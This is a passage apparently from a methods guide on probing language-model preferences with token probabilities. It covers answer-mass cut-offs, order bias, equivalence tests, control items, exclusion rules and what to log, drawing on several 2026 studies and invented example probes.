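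These averages combine outcomes with very different reliabilities. Differences between models in how they valued human oversight had a reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for shutdown. The estimate was zero for deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means that the five formats could not reliably distinguish the five models on that outcome. It does not show that the models are indifferent to it.

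## What values make a probe unusable?

Researchers have no standard cut-off for answer mass. Published cut-offs range from 0.0001 to 0.90, partly because they guard against different faults. The answer mass a probe needs and the order bias it can tolerate depend on the size of the effect the researcher wants to claim.

### Cut-offs in use

Guo and colleagues treat a median answer mass below 0.5 as a collapse, because most of the next-token probability then lies outside the labels on at least half of the items. This threshold works well as a warning, but a probe above it can still be poor. With an answer stem, Falcon-7B has a median of 0.532, so nearly half of the probability on a typical item is still outside the labels.

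Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random whole number between 1 and N and computed the probability of every number. Ansari discarded readings with an answer mass below 0.0001 because a ratio of two near-zero quantities is numerically meaningless. The main comparisons required a mass of at least 0.10, because a reading with less describes only a small minority of the model's behavior. This second reason holds however precise the numbers are, but the reason for the 0.0001 cut-off is too strong as a general rule, since scores with far less mass sometimes rank answers well.

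In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models choose how much to take from or give to a shared resource. They required valid answers to hold at least 0.90 of the probability among the five tokens that the interface returned. They excluded readings below that threshold from any analysis that needed the whole distribution, and never filled in the missing part.

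These cut-offs also apply to different quantities. Ansari counts a number only if the model stops writing right after it. With N set to 5 and a reply that began "Answer:", Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.797 but almost never stopped after it, so its mass was below 0.00005. This result would pass a first-token check with a cut-off of 0.5 but fail Ansari's lowest cut-off.

Other studies report a value without setting a cut-off. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four open models classify 768 patients as at HIGH or LOW risk of diabetes. The answer mass, summed over differently capitalised and spaced versions of each word, averaged at least 0.999 for every model and never fell below 0.98 for any patient in any condition. This shows that a plain question with a one-word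 answer can keep nearly all the probability on the labels.

### How much the missing probability could change

A cut-off can be derived from what the missing replies might have contained. Suppose that every reply eventually settles on A or B, including those that open with some other token. If all of those other replies chose B, A's share of the answers would be just P(A). If they all chose A, its share would be P(A) plus the missing probability. With μ for the answer mass,

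P(A) ≤ A's share ≤ P(A) + 1 − μ

The renormalised score always lies in this range, because renormalising splits the missing replies in the same proportions as the visible ones. Giving missing options equal shares is also an assumption, and Jian and colleagues note that their version of it does not bound any option's true probability.

The condition from Wiegreffe and colleagues, described earlier, is a second reason for the floor used by Guo and colleagues, because when answer mass is below 0.5, the missing replies could overturn any preference. Claims about the size of a preference need much more mass, because at a mass of exactly 0.5, A's share could fall anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide.

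The range matters most when a researcher compares two conditions. Here is an invented probe before and after fine-tuning.

| | P(A) | P(B) | Answer mass | Renormalised share of A | Possible share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 60% | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| After | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 90% | 0.36 to 0.96 |

The probability of A falls by 0.23, but the reported preference for A rises by 30 points because B loses a larger share of its probability. The true change could be anything from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 37. A researcher who measured answer mass only before the fine-tuning would have found 0.98 and seen no problem, so both answer mass and order bias need checking in every condition of a comparison.

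A rise in A's share is certain only if the later P(A) is greater than one minus the earlier P(B). In the example, the later P(A) is 0.36, well short of the 0.61 required. A quicker test uses the fact that the renormalised score can't be wrong by more than the missing probability. The direction of a shift is therefore safe if the shift is larger than the missing probabilities of the two conditions added together. A mass of 0.95 in each condition is enough for a shift of more than 10 points, and a mass of 0.99 is enough for a shift of more than 2 points. The lowest mass that Liu and colleagues observed, if it occurred in both conditions, would be enough for any shift of more than 4 points.

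For a score averaged over many items, the range is as wide as the average missing probability, so you can calculate its width from the mean answer mass. The mean is a poor guide to how many items fail, however.

A researcher can narrow these worst-case limits by letting the model finish the replies that don't open with a label. If 80% of those replies in the second condition went on to choose A, its share would be 0.84 and the rise would be real. If only 30% did, its share would be 0.54 and the preference for A would have weakened. The range assumes that every reply chooses A or B, so if some replies refuse to choose, the researcher should report separate shares for A, B and neither. The lower limit also fails if "A" is sometimes the first word of a sentence rather than a label.

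### How much order bias is too much

The same position effect can invalidate one claim but not another. For a claim about the model's choice on a particular item, the content preference has to outweigh the position effect, so that the model picks the same option in both orders. For a claim about the average preference, the researcher can average over both orders. The position effect can then be larger than the content preference without biasing the result, unless it is so strong that content hardly influences the choice.

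If the orders are not balanced, the position effect has to be small compared with the effect claimed. When option X comes first in a share f of the prompts and the position effect is d, order adds

d × (2f − 1)

to the average score for X. Suppose that d is 0.15 and that X comes first in 50% of the prompts before an intervention and 60% afterwards. Order alone then raises the score by 3 points, which could be the whole of a small reported effect.

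An intervention can also change the position effect. Suppose a model chooses X with probability 0.70 when X comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, and after fine-tuning these become 0.90 and 0.60. The average has risen from 0.65 to 0.75, but the entire rise comes from the prompts that list X first. Fine-tuning may have increased the model's preference for X, its bias toward the first option, or both. A shift that appears in each order separately is much better evidence of a change in preference.

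### Showing that order makes no important difference

An equivalence test can establish that order doesn't matter, whereas an ordinary significance test can't, because a small or noisy study will often find no significant difference even when there is one. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and a result passes both if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

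Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, applied this to the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam with five options per question. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions with the options in their original order and again after shuffling, and Ku set the margin at 2 percentage points. If a model is right on b questions only in the original order and on c questions only after the shuffle, out of n, then

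difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the difference. Ku's counts give these results.

| Model | Right only in original order | Right only after shuffling | Difference in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 0.0 | −1.3 to +1.3 |
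| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 150 | 158 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 130 | 129 | −0.1 | −2.6 to +2.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the two small models at the bottom fail the equivalence test. The Llama version fails despite almost no difference between the orders. Even with a difference of exactly zero, a model could pass only if fewer than 159 of its 1,037 answers changed between right and wrong.

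Ku justifies the margin on the grounds that the larger question set has enough statistical power for it. Enough power makes the test feasible, but it doesn't show that a 2-point difference is too small to matter. A researcher who wants to claim that an intervention has a 3-point effect needs a margin well below 3 points, whatever the sample size.

Equal accuracy in two arrangements is also weak evidence that order doesn't affect individual answers. The 7B model switched between right and wrong on 308 questions, about 30% of the total. Ku attributes these changes to chance because gains and losses were nearly equal. But a shuffle moves some right answers into a favoured position and others out of it, so a position bias would also produce balanced changes. Chance could still plausibly explain many of them, since when Ku sampled the same model five times, it gave the same answer every time on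 only 35% of the questions.

For a preference probe, the mean position effect should be tested against the margin. If the position effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across items, the probe needs at least 271 items to pass with a margin of 0.02, and more if the measured mean isn't exactly zero. The mean absolute effect should be reported alongside the mean effect.

### Four invented probes

These checks work best in a fixed order, since a failure at one step makes the later numbers hard to interpret.

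1. Ask some control items, which are questions with known answers in the same format. If the model fails them, look for a fault in the prompt or the scoring code.
2. Measure the answer mass in every order and every condition, and work out the possible range of the score. If the range leaves the claim open, repair the probe and start again.
3. Compare the position effect with the content preference and with the effect claimed.
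4. Only then interpret the preference.

The table shows four invented probes of whether a model prefers cautious plans to risky ones. Each probe has 300 items, asked with the options in both orders, and the figures are typical of most of its items. The middle columns give the renormalised probability of the cautious plan.

| Probe | Median answer mass | Cautious plan first | Cautious plan second | Mean | Position effect |
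|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Dominated by order | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Low mass | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| No preference | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The sound probe is usable as it is. Its mean is 0.24 above an even split, which is six times the position effect, and the missing probability could change the mean by only about 0.01. If the model passes the control items, the researcher can report a preference for cautious plans.

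Since order dominates the probe, the first thing to check is the scoring code. If the script doesn't exchange the options when it scores the swapped prompt, a model that always picks the cautious plan will appear to flip every time. The same mistake makes a model that always answers A appear perfectly consistent, so the code is worth checking even when the result looks clean. If the code is right, the researcher can let the model reason before it answers, change the labels, or ask about each plan separately, and then measure both diagnostics again. If order still dominates, the mean of 0.53 isn't evidence of indifference, and the researcher should report that the probe could not detect a preference.

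In the low-mass probe, the actual probability of the label for the cautious plan is only about 0.02, so the plan's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Yet the probe looks almost as good as the sound one in every column except the first. The repair depends on the most probable token. A bare space suggests a missing separator, an opening such as "Sure" calls for an answer stem, and a reasoning marker means the researcher is scoring too early. If the model is refusing, the researcher should count the refusals before trying a stem, since a stem can hide them.

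The last probe passes both checks and shows no preference. The model may be indifferent between the plans, but an even split could also come from a fault that neither check detects. For example, a bug might have cut the text of the plans from the prompt, leaving only the labels A and B. The model could still choose between them with high answer mass and little order bias. It might also have misunderstood the question.

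### Control items

A good control for the last probe is to ask which plan in each of the same pairs is more cautious, with the right answers split evenly between the two positions. If the model gets 39 of 40 right, it can clearly tell the plans apart and express a choice, which makes indifference a much better explanation for the even split in the original probe. If it gets only 21 right, that even split is not evidence about its preferences. A model that guessed would get 30 or more of the 40 right only about once in 900 runs, so even a small set of controls can be informative.

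Controls with known answers can show that a probe is usable even when its answer mass is very low. When Guo and colleagues read Qwen3-4B's reading-comprehension answers from letters with a leading space, the mass was so small that it would have failed any of the cut-offs above. The choices were still right on 97.5% of the questions with the answer in the note and 41.7% of the others.

Opinions and judgements have no answer key, but a researcher may still know which way an answer should move. Liu and colleagues told their models how much worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, or the reverse. HIGH should become more probable when a missed case goes from twice to twenty times as bad as a false alarm, and less probable when a false alarm becomes worse by the same ratios. They tested four models with three wordings each, and only 2 of the 12 combinations moved in the right direction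 both times, although the answer mass was nearly perfect throughout. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably use this information in their decisions. That is a reasonable reading, but such a test is difficult to use as a control because a failure may come from the model's ability or from the instrument. Controls should therefore be tasks that the model can certainly do.

Some controls test the code without a language model. Ansari ran the output of two ordinary random number generators through the analysis. On a scale where 0 is a perfectly even spread, the results were 0.0040 and 0.0087, so the code didn't create a preference where there was none. For a probe that finds no preference, it matters more to check that the code can detect one, since code that flattened every distribution would also pass Ansari's test. The researcher can feed in made-up answers that are all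 the cautious plan and check that the score is 100%.

Easy controls show only that a probe can detect large differences. To learn how small a preference it can detect, the researcher can improve one option slightly, as with the free museum ticket in the earlier example, and check whether the score changes. An equivalence test can then put a limit on the preference. If the 300 items have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 90% interval for the mean runs from 0.48 to 0.52, which rules out an average preference of 5 points or more in either direction.

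### Dropping items or rejecting the probe

When only some items fail, the researcher has to decide whether to drop them or reject the whole probe, and the most useful evidence is why they failed. If most of the failing items share the same unwanted top token, the fault is probably in the template, and it makes more sense to repair the probe and rerun it. If the failures are few and have unrelated causes, dropping them may do little harm.

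The bounds argument shows how much harm it could do. If the researcher drops a share q of the items and the rest have a mean score of m, the mean for the full set lies between

(1 − q) × m and (1 − q) × m + q

If 20% of the items are dropped and the rest have a mean of 70%, the mean for the full set could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. That whole range is above 50%, so the claim that the model prefers the option on average still holds. If the kept items had a mean of 60%, the range would be 48% to 68%, and the claim could be false.

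Dropping items can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a model picks the cautious plan on 120 of 200 items, or 60%. After fine-tuning, it refuses to answer 50 items, and it used to pick the risky plan on 40 of them. It makes the same choices as before on the remaining 150, so its score is now 110 out of 150, or 73%. Comparing the same 150 items in both conditions removes the false increase, because the earlier score on them was also 73%. But this comparison leaves out the main change, which is that the model now refuses a quarter of the questions. Researchers should therefore report both the results for the shared items and the number of refusals in each condition.

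Some exclusion rules favour particular kinds of answer. Montero-Porras and colleagues point out that models easily meet their 0.90 requirement if they put nearly all their probability on one value, but may fail it if they spread the probability over many. In their version with 31 permitted numbers, a model that gave every number the same probability would have only 16% of it in the top five tokens, assuming one token per number, so it would fail the check despite following the instructions perfectly. Dropping items where the choice flips causes a similar bias, because it leaves the items where the model had the strongest preference. Items that flip should normally stay in the average, with the flip rate reported next to it.

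Ansari's list of excluded readings is a good example of how to handle unusable values. At N = 30, the 0.10 cut-off removed three combinations of model and prompt. One of them, the base version of Mistral-7B, was only 0.061 from an even spread and would have ranked as the most even model in the study, but its answer mass was 0.027. Excluding it put OLMo-2-7B first, which was almost as even at 0.063 and had an answer mass of 0.995. Ansari also reports that an excluded pair of Gemma models changed in the same direction after instruction tuning as the 15 pairs that stayed in, so readers can see that the exclusions didn't produce the main result.

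### Fixing the cut-offs in advance

A researcher who chooses a cut-off after seeing the results can keep or remove an inconvenient model without breaking any rule. SmolLM2's median mass of 0.39 on the forecasting prompt would pass a cut-off of 0.10 and fail one of 0.5, and both values have a published justification. The researcher could also adjust the margin of an equivalence test or the number of repairs to try. It is safer to choose the prompt using pilot questions, write down the cut-offs, and then run the probe on questions that weren't used to make those decisions.

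Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how much this can affect a conclusion. In one test, 12 versions of open models saw a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and a threshold that this probability had to exceed, then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 for responsiveness to the threshold, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. Moon decided beforehand that a score of at least 0.30 would be a clear yes, and that a 95% interval entirely below 0.10 would be a clear no.

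The average score was 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.039), which is significantly above zero (p < 0.001). Without the limits, it could have supported a claim that the models respond to the threshold, but under Moon's rule the result was clearly negative. The evidence that Moon set the rule first is good but incomplete, because the record of the plan is self-attested and the only external timestamp dates from after the models had answered this test.

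## What should be stored and reported with each result?

A results table often contains only the renormalised score, averaged over items and orders. Readers can't recover the answer mass from a renormalised score, or the order effect from an average, so researchers have to save both when they run the probe.

Running the probe again later may not recover information that wasn't stored, because developers update and withdraw their hosted models. Huang counts the model version, the exact form of the request and the date as part of the system being measured. Later analysis is also limited to what was recorded. Żatuchin could look for order bias only in the runs where the earlier researchers had noted which position the model chose.

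### A study that saved both kinds of probability

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that take both images and text. The models labelled each input U for unsafe or S for safe, under fifteen wordings of the same request. The saved files contain two probabilities for each label, one renormalised over U and S and one over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the second by the first gives the answer mass.

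All fifteen wordings included an instruction to begin with the label, but mean answer mass still ranged from almost 1 for the Qwen3-VL models to 0.588 for Llama-3.2-11B on HoliSafe-Bench, one of the two benchmarks. Weng and colleagues also measured how much each input's score varied between wordings. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the renormalised and whole-vocabulary scores ranked the inputs by this variation in almost the same way (correlation 0.998). For Llama on HoliSafe-Bench, the correlation was only 0.107, so the two scores gave largely different rankings of which inputs were most unstable. Neither ranking is necessarily right, because the whole-vocabulary score also changes with the model's probability of beginning with something other than a label. A researcher who had saved only the renormalised scores would not have known that the rankings differed.

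Saving the scores also made it possible to do later analysis without rerunning the models, which had taken about 55 GPU-hours. Weng and colleagues compared thirteen ways of combining the wordings, and tried 12,912 subsets of them for each model and benchmark, with negligible extra compute. However, all fifteen wordings name the unsafe label before the safe one, so no analysis of these files can measure order bias.

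### One record for each item and order

The natural unit to store is a single reading, meaning one item in one order under one condition. This is an example record for the invented question about Lisbon and Oslo.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item and order | travel-017, order 1 of 2 | Links the two halves of a swapped pair |
| Rendered prompt | Full text, ending in a line break | Reveals a missing separator |
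| Option order | Lisbon, Oslo | Position effect |
| Label mapping | A = Lisbon, B = Oslo | Label effect |
| Label token IDs | A: 32, B: 33 | Shows which version of each letter the script read |
| Raw log-probabilities | A: −0.478, B: −1.171 | Every score can be recomputed from these |
| Answer mass | 0.93 | Check on the labels |
| Unrestricted argmax | "A" | Shows what the model is about to write |
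| Top tokens | "A" 0.62, "B" 0.31, "I" 0.04, "Both" 0.01, and so on to 20 | Helps find the cause of low mass |
| Model and tokeniser | Name and exact revision of each | Lets others rerun the probe |
| Template | Chat template version; no answer stem | Explains changes in the prompt's ending |
| Date | 5 October 2026 | Dates any unannounced update |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 requested, 0 used | Shows whether the model reasoned |

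The second record would have the same item name, with Oslo as A and Lisbon as B. Option order and label mapping need separate fields even when A always comes first, because a later run may vary them independently.

It is safer to store log-probabilities than rounded probabilities. An answer mass of 5 × 10⁻¹² rounds to 0.0000 at four decimal places, and the ratio between the labels is lost. Saving the log-probabilities of a few label variants, such as the letters with a leading space, also lets a researcher correct the score without rerunning the model if the script read the wrong token.

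If the questions are confidential, the rendered prompt can be replaced with a hash, a short string computed from the text that shows whether two prompts are identical without revealing either. A hash can't show what is wrong with a prompt, so the prompt's last few characters should also be stored if they reveal nothing confidential. Guo and colleagues print much of such a record for one forecasting item, including the end of the prompt, the six most probable tokens, the total probability of the permitted numbers and the model's continuation. The most probable token is "A", with a probability that rounds to 1.0, and the next is "Answer", with 3.36 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a reader can see that the model is answering a different question.

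The record should also name the evaluation software and its version. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared format for evaluation results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the software. Its guide for contributors also shows why the date matters, since some developers put a date in the model's name (gpt-4o-2024-11-20) and others don't (gemini-2.5-pro).

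Storage is rarely an obstacle. A record like this takes about 2.5 kilobytes as plain text, assuming a short prompt and twenty top tokens, so 1,000 items in two orders take 5 megabytes. Saving the whole distribution, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes for each, takes 512 kilobytes per reading, or about a gigabyte for all 2,000 readings. That is manageable for a single probe, but the labels, their variants and the top twenty tokens are enough for most purposes. If the model reasons first, its reasoning should be saved too, and 5,000 tokens would add roughly 20 kilobytes to each record.

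### What to print beside the score

Readers of a paper need a summary of these records next to each headline number. The table shows such summaries for two of the four invented probes about cautious and risky plans, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Probe | Preference for the cautious plan | Answer mass: median, minimum | Readings below 0.5 | Order effect: signed, absolute | Flip rate | Items excluded |
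|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.74 (0.72 to 0.76) | 0.99, 0.71 | 0 of 600 | +0.04 (0.03 to 0.05), 0.07 | 11% (8% to 15%) | 0 of 300 |
| Dominated by order | Not measurable | 0.98, 0.66 | 0 of 600 | +0.40 (0.39 to 0.41), 0.40 | 91% (87% to 94%) | 0 of 300 |

The preference is the mean over both orders. The second row omits the mean, 0.53, because readers could mistake it for indifference. It belongs in the data file with the individual readings. In the first row, the absolute order effect is larger than the signed one because the order effect on some items favored the second option.

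If a study compares conditions, its results table should have a row for each one. If the researcher excluded any items, the table should give the number excluded from each condition, and the text should give the reasons.

The results should also include a sentence about each failed probe. For the invented probe with low answer mass, it could read: "The model's preference between cautious and risky plans remains unknown, because the median answer mass was 0.03, all 600 readings fell below the preset floor of 0.5, and the most probable first token was 'Sure' in 512 of them." Reporting this gives the next researcher a likely cause of the failure and lets readers know that the probe was tried.

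### What evaluation software saves

Most researchers don't write their own logging code, so what they save depends on their software's settings. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks on language models, saves the exact version of its code and details of the computing environment and tokeniser with the results, according to the *entry points* page of its documentation.

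The readings for individual items go into separate files, but only if sample logging was on during the run. The *User Guide* for lmms-eval, a related program for models that also handle images, describes a similar option. Batzner and colleagues describe the item files from lm-evaluation-harness as containing a log-probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. If the options are single-token labels and the log-probabilities come from the whole vocabulary, a researcher can get the answer mass by converting them to probabilities and adding them up. Some researchers may therefore be able to compute the answer mass for old results from files they already have.

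*Log Files*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, logs the input, output, target and score of every sample by default. It keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail, unless the researcher asks for all of them. If the label probabilities appear only in the raw responses, a small pilot could make the logging look complete, but the full run will lose most of the probabilities.

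Inspect also numbers samples automatically when they have no IDs. UK AISI warns that these numbers can't be used to match samples between runs once the dataset has been shuffled. Swapped pairs also need matching, so each item should have a permanent ID that doesn't depend on its position in the file.

The documentation for HELM, an evaluation program from Stanford University's CRFM centre, describes a field in each request's record that maps each label to its option, such as B to the second choice. Another field shows whether the program cut the prompt to fit the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in). This second field would help catch one version of the fault described earlier, in which the text of the options never reached the model.

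### Do shared formats have room for the diagnostics?

Batzner and colleagues propose a format with one kind of record for a whole run and another for each item. Their database already holds results for 22,235 models, and they provide programs that convert logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. Neither kind of record has a top-level field for answer mass, option order or log-probabilities, and the format rejects unknown top-level fields. Researchers could store these values in the metadata slot of each item's record. The format already has a place for the number of reasoning tokens used.

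The metadata slot is a partial solution, because different researchers would choose different names and definitions, and software couldn't compare their values. Three details of the current design would also cause trouble for preference probes:

- For multiple-choice results from lm-evaluation-harness, the converter takes the option with the highest log-probability as the model's output. The published description doesn't mention keeping the log-probabilities of the others.
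- If a sample has no numerical score, the same converter gives it a score of 0 and marks it as incorrect, so a failed reading looks the same as a wrong answer.
- The format identifies an item's content by a hash of the raw input and the reference answer. If the input includes the options, swapping them changes the hash, and the two halves of a pair appear to be unrelated items.

An optional field for answer mass would probably stay mostly empty unless evaluation software filled it in automatically. The field for the platform that hosted the model is "unreported" or "unknown" for over 98% of the runs in the database. This is partly because 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and because the format has a different field for models run locally.

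Contributors have added a field when at least one published result or existing program reported its value, most contributors thought it was needed to interpret or reuse a score, and they expected others to be able to report it. Answer mass clearly meets the first condition, but the third is harder to meet because many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities. Option order should be easier to add, since whoever writes the prompt always knows it.

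Other proposals call for item-level data without settling what each item should include. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that total scores alone are not enough to assess whether an evaluation is valid, and its archive has 10 million responses to 155,000 items. Other researchers could calculate flip rates from released responses if the original researchers ran both orders, but they could not calculate answer mass from files that contain only the chosen letters. The example rows in NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, for instance, have the expected answer, the response, a score and the repeat number, but no probabilities.

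### Is the extra work worth it?

Asking every question in both orders doubles the cost, but the added amount is small when answers are short. Batzner and colleagues estimate costs for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output. A second order would add about two cents at the lowest prices they consider and about a dollar at the highest. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the second order costs about $50 at the highest price. At that price, a study with ten models and five conditions would spend about $2,500 on the second order.

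A researcher can save money by asking half as many questions, each in both orders. If the researcher reads the probabilities directly, this widens the interval for the average preference by at most 41% compared with asking every question once in a random order. The interval widens less when order matters, because averaging within pairs removes the variation that order causes. Alternatively, the researcher can ask a random 200 of the 1,000 questions in both orders and the rest once, each in a random order. This costs 20% more than asking every question once, and it measures the flip rate to within about 7 percentage points at worst, or 4 points if the rate is near 10%. If the rate is high, the researcher can pay to ask the other 800 in their second order.

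Answer mass is harder to measure through a closed interface than order bias is. Huang estimated position effects for ten closed models by sampling their replies, without token probabilities. For answer mass, the record can hold whatever the interface returned, such as the top twenty tokens and the bounds they imply, or the number of valid replies out of the number sampled. The record should state which it contains.

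Crowded tables are also a fair complaint, since a paper with twenty probes and five conditions would need a hundred rows. Huang's main table is dense but still readable. It has a row for each of the 23 configurations, gives every estimate with the half-width of its interval, and marks configurations with too few readable answers with a symbol. The exact counts are in a supplement. A paper with less space could print the median answer mass, the flip rate and the number of exclusions beside each score and put the rest in a data file, but it should still print the full row for probes that fail.

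The main objection is that good values for order bias and answer mass may give readers too much confidence in a score. In the image-safety study, Qwen3-VL-4B had a mean answer mass of 0.998 on the UnsafeBench images, yet the probability it gave to "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.26 across the fifteen wordings. With a wording of middling quality, the model was 94% confident in its labels on average but right only 65.5% of the time. Marking this result "passed" would have misled readers. It is better to print the values themselves and state what the researcher varied, for example "two orders, one wording", so readers know that nobody tested other wordings.
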